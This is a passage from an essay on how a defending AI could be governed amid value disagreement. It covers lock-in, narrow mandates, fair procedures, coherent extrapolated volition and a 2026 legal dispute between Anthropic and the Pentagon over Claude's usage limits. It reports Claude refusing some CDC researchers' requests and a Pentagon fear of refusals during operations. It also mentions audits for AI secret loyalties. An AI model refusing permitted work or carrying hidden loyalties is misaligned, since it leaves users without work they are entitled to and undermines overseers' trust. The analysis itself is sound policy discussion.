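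The paper recommends that developers set and enforce rules against such misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable models with several parties. Governments should also buy AI for critical systems from more than one company. Buying from several suppliers is probably the most dependable of these measures, because it still helps if an audit misses something. But a defender made of several systems from rival companies would be slower and harder to run, and a government that feared an imminent attack might not accept that.

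An AI that obeys its principal in everything will obey an order to arrest the opposition. Rules against such misuse create a new problem, because they give whoever writes them a say in which orders the AI refuses. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* argues that nobody can trust any individual, company or government to protect people's liberties indefinitely, and concludes that developers should make AI more libertarian. Reason is a libertarian magazine, and a socialist or a religious conservative who accepted its argument about trust would write different rules.

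### Lock-in and continuing conflict

In a decisive transition, the winner's values may become permanent, which matters even if the winner is probably good. Suppose that in each decade people have a 20 per cent chance of replacing a bad regime with a good one, and a good regime has a 5 per cent chance of giving way to a bad one. In the long run, people live under good regimes 20 ÷ (20 + 5) = 80 per cent of the time, and a bad regime lasts 50 years on average. If a decisive transition instead installs one regime for ever, with an 80 per cent chance that it's good, people are just as likely to live under a good regime, but there is a 20 per cent chance that they never escape a bad one.

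Lock-in also stops people from correcting moral mistakes. A principal in 1800 who sincerely believed in a defensible morality might have locked in slavery, or a law that denied women the vote. A decisive winner who takes moral uncertainty seriously should therefore try to keep the future open, for example by limiting its own power to an agreed period. Goertzel's AI nanny had such a limit, but it would have depended on the machine itself complying.

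A gradual transition can also end in lock-in. If AI surveillance and automated police made every regime a tenth as likely to fall in any given year, good regimes would still be in power 80 per cent of the time in the long run. But the average bad regime would last 500 years instead of 50, which would be practically permanent for the people living under it.

Until then, a gradual transition would mostly mean existing human conflicts fought with stronger weapons. Mateusz expects that if neither America nor China gained a decisive advantage, the result could resemble the Cold War, with displays of force and proxy wars that might grow into the most destructive war in history. Even a large lead might not be decisive. Besides Afghanistan, Mateusz counts Vietnam and Iraq as wars in which a far stronger United States failed to impose its preferred government. Even if each side's AI were perfectly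 aligned with its own government, the other government would call it hostile.

The race could also change the side people hoped would win. Mateusz warns that a project to secure the future for American democracy might concentrate power in a small group of officials and AI developers, corrupt their values and weaken the democracy it was supposed to protect.

### A mandate to prevent mass death

One reply to the objection is that a defending AI doesn't need a complete theory of the good. Almost everyone opposes millions of deaths, including most people who disagree about religion, taxes and forms of government. If the AI's only job were to prevent those deaths, people could deal with their other disagreements later.

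Gabriel's work partly supports this. He describes an "overlapping consensus", in which people endorse the same principle for different reasons. For example, some support human rights because they think life is sacred, and others because such rights reduce suffering. African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all contain support for the idea that people deserve some protection from physical violence. Positive rights, which would oblige an AI to provide people with goods and services, have much less support. A narrow mandate can therefore be based on the moral principles that people agree on most.

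But people who agree on the aim can disagree about what to sacrifice for it. Suppose the defender monitors a million large computing jobs, of which 100 are dangerous, and it stops 99 per cent of the dangerous ones and mistakenly stops 1 per cent of the rest. It would stop 99 dangerous jobs and about 10,000 harmless ones, some of which might be running hospitals or an opposition party's campaign. Opposition to mass death doesn't settle whether stopping that many harmless jobs is acceptable, and the three groups in the voting example could all oppose mass death without changing their votes.

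Governments also threaten mass death. Nuclear deterrence works by convincing an enemy that if it attacks, millions of its people will be killed. A defender that took its mandate literally would have to disable these weapons, and the countries that own them would regard it as hostile. If its builders exempted nuclear weapons, the mandate would no longer cover one of the most likely causes of mass death.

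The mandate works much better for protection that doesn't require force against anyone. People with very different values can all use a vaccine or a software patch. The mandate is less useful when the defender has to decide whom to attack, and LeCun's comparison with the police requires that kind of defence.

### Fair procedures

People in a democracy can pass laws without agreeing about values. Most accept decisions they dislike if they had a fair say and can try to reverse them later. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly recommends that AI follow principles that come out of a fair process of public deliberation and that people actively endorse. Some projects have begun to ask representative samples of the public, or the communities AI affects most, what the principles should be. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from citizens' assemblies, whose organisers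 choose members to represent a whole population.

This is a good answer to the Condorcet cycle. The three groups can't find a policy that no majority wants to replace, but they can agree on a voting method before they know which policy it favours. Gabriel discusses a stricter version of this idea, John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Gabriel thinks these people would probably choose safe AI and rule out actions that benefit nobody, and might also insist on opportunities for human control. In a defending AI, human control could conflict with safety, since waiting for a person's approval can give an attacker hours.

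A fair procedure also needs an agreed set of voters, and there isn't one for a defender that acts across borders. An American election gives nobody in Brazil a say over what an American AI does to Brazilian computers. Early attempts at worldwide principles were not very representative. Gabriel cites a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines that found growing agreement on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But private companies had written the largest share, and few came from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia. The guidelines also differed on what the principles meant. "Fairness" might require only an unbiased process, or that the benefits of AI reach everybody.

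Procedures for choosing the AI's values, such as voting, suit a gradual transition better than a decisive one. The losers of a vote accept the result partly because they might win the next one. If the result were locked in, there would be no next vote, so the losers would have good reason to fight over the procedure itself.

### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI should pursue humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act where these wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. Its programmers wouldn't have to write down the right values, and their own values would get no special weight.

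Better information would probably resolve part of the disagreement. If one group prefers the strike policy because it underestimates false alarms, and the home group prefers its own policy because it underestimates hostile AI, learning more would bring them closer together. But if one group values safety more and the other independence, they might know everything and still disagree. Gabriel raises this difficulty about any plan to follow informed preferences. According to the philosopher David Hume, a perfectly rational and well-informed person can still want anything, including to harm others.

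The result also depends on choices somebody has to make about the procedure, such as whether to include children, future people or animals, and how much to change a person before the wishes are no longer her own. Even if those choices were sensible, people couldn't easily check the answer. If an AI correctly discovered that humanity would want something surprising, it would look much like a misaligned AI falsely claiming the same thing.

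Yudkowsky's instruction to hold back where wishes conflict is a useful safeguard, but in an emergency holding back is also a choice. If people's extrapolated wishes conflicted over the blackout, the AI would leave the power on, as one of the two moral views recommends. Coherent extrapolated volition might be a reasonable aim for a later period in which nobody is under attack. Until then, a defending AI would need instructions from people as they are now.

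### Who decides what is hostile

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed how hard it is to agree on who counts as a threat, even within one democracy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that a coalition of democracies should lead in AI. Anthropic then clashed with the US government over what the company's AI should be allowed to do.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. When the Pentagon asked Anthropic in the autumn of 2025 to allow "all lawful uses", the company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

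Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision, given the harm a mistake could do. It also argued that AI allowed forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a lawful use could still be an abuse. Amodei accepted that military decisions belonged to the government and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The company said that giving up its limits on weapons and surveillance would betray its founding purpose.

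The Pentagon thought that a private company should not limit what an elected government could lawfully do. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations and said that "unelected tech executives" would not decide the fate of the armed forces. The Pentagon also feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, said the company had wanted officials to call it in real time for permission to make an exception.

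Each side had a reasonable fear. A company that can decide which operations an army's AI will support has power that no voter gave it. But the government loses one of the checks that soldiers and officials used to provide if its AI does anything it considers lawful. OpenAI settled the same question differently. Reason reports that its contract allows "all lawful purposes" and rules out autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control, which leaves much of the decision to the Pentagon.

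On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, which treats a company as a danger to national security, or compel it to provide its services under the Defense Production Act, which treats a company as essential. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

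In a memo of 2 March giving the government's reasons, Michael described Claude as a black box controlled by "a hostile party". Two days later, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos.

The California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The government had relied on a law about the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The judge found no real evidence that Anthropic would do so, and undisputed evidence that it couldn't access or change its models once the Pentagon had them. She concluded that the government was free to choose another supplier but had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it.

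On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different law. According to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude. At the hearing in May, a judge in the majority had called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent.

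The courts viewed the same incidents differently. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The California judge noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. According to Steptoe's summary, the appeals court treated refusals at one agency as evidence that the Pentagon's fear was reasonable.

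A defensive AI under orders to protect the Pentagon from hostile parties would have needed to know which of these definitions to use. If hostility means a bad motive, the AI has to judge what people intend, and a careful attacker will hide that. If hostility means any conduct that might interfere with an operation, it includes a supplier's refusal to take part for reasons of conscience. The broader definition makes sense for a purchasing department, which risks only choosing the wrong software. It would be dangerous for an AI that can disable other people's computers, because it would turn a contract dispute into grounds for an attack.

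The case is still open. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The courts have spent more than eight months on whether one well-known company is a threat. An AI that has to respond to an attack within minutes can't wait for them, so whoever deploys it has to choose its definition of "hostile" in advance.
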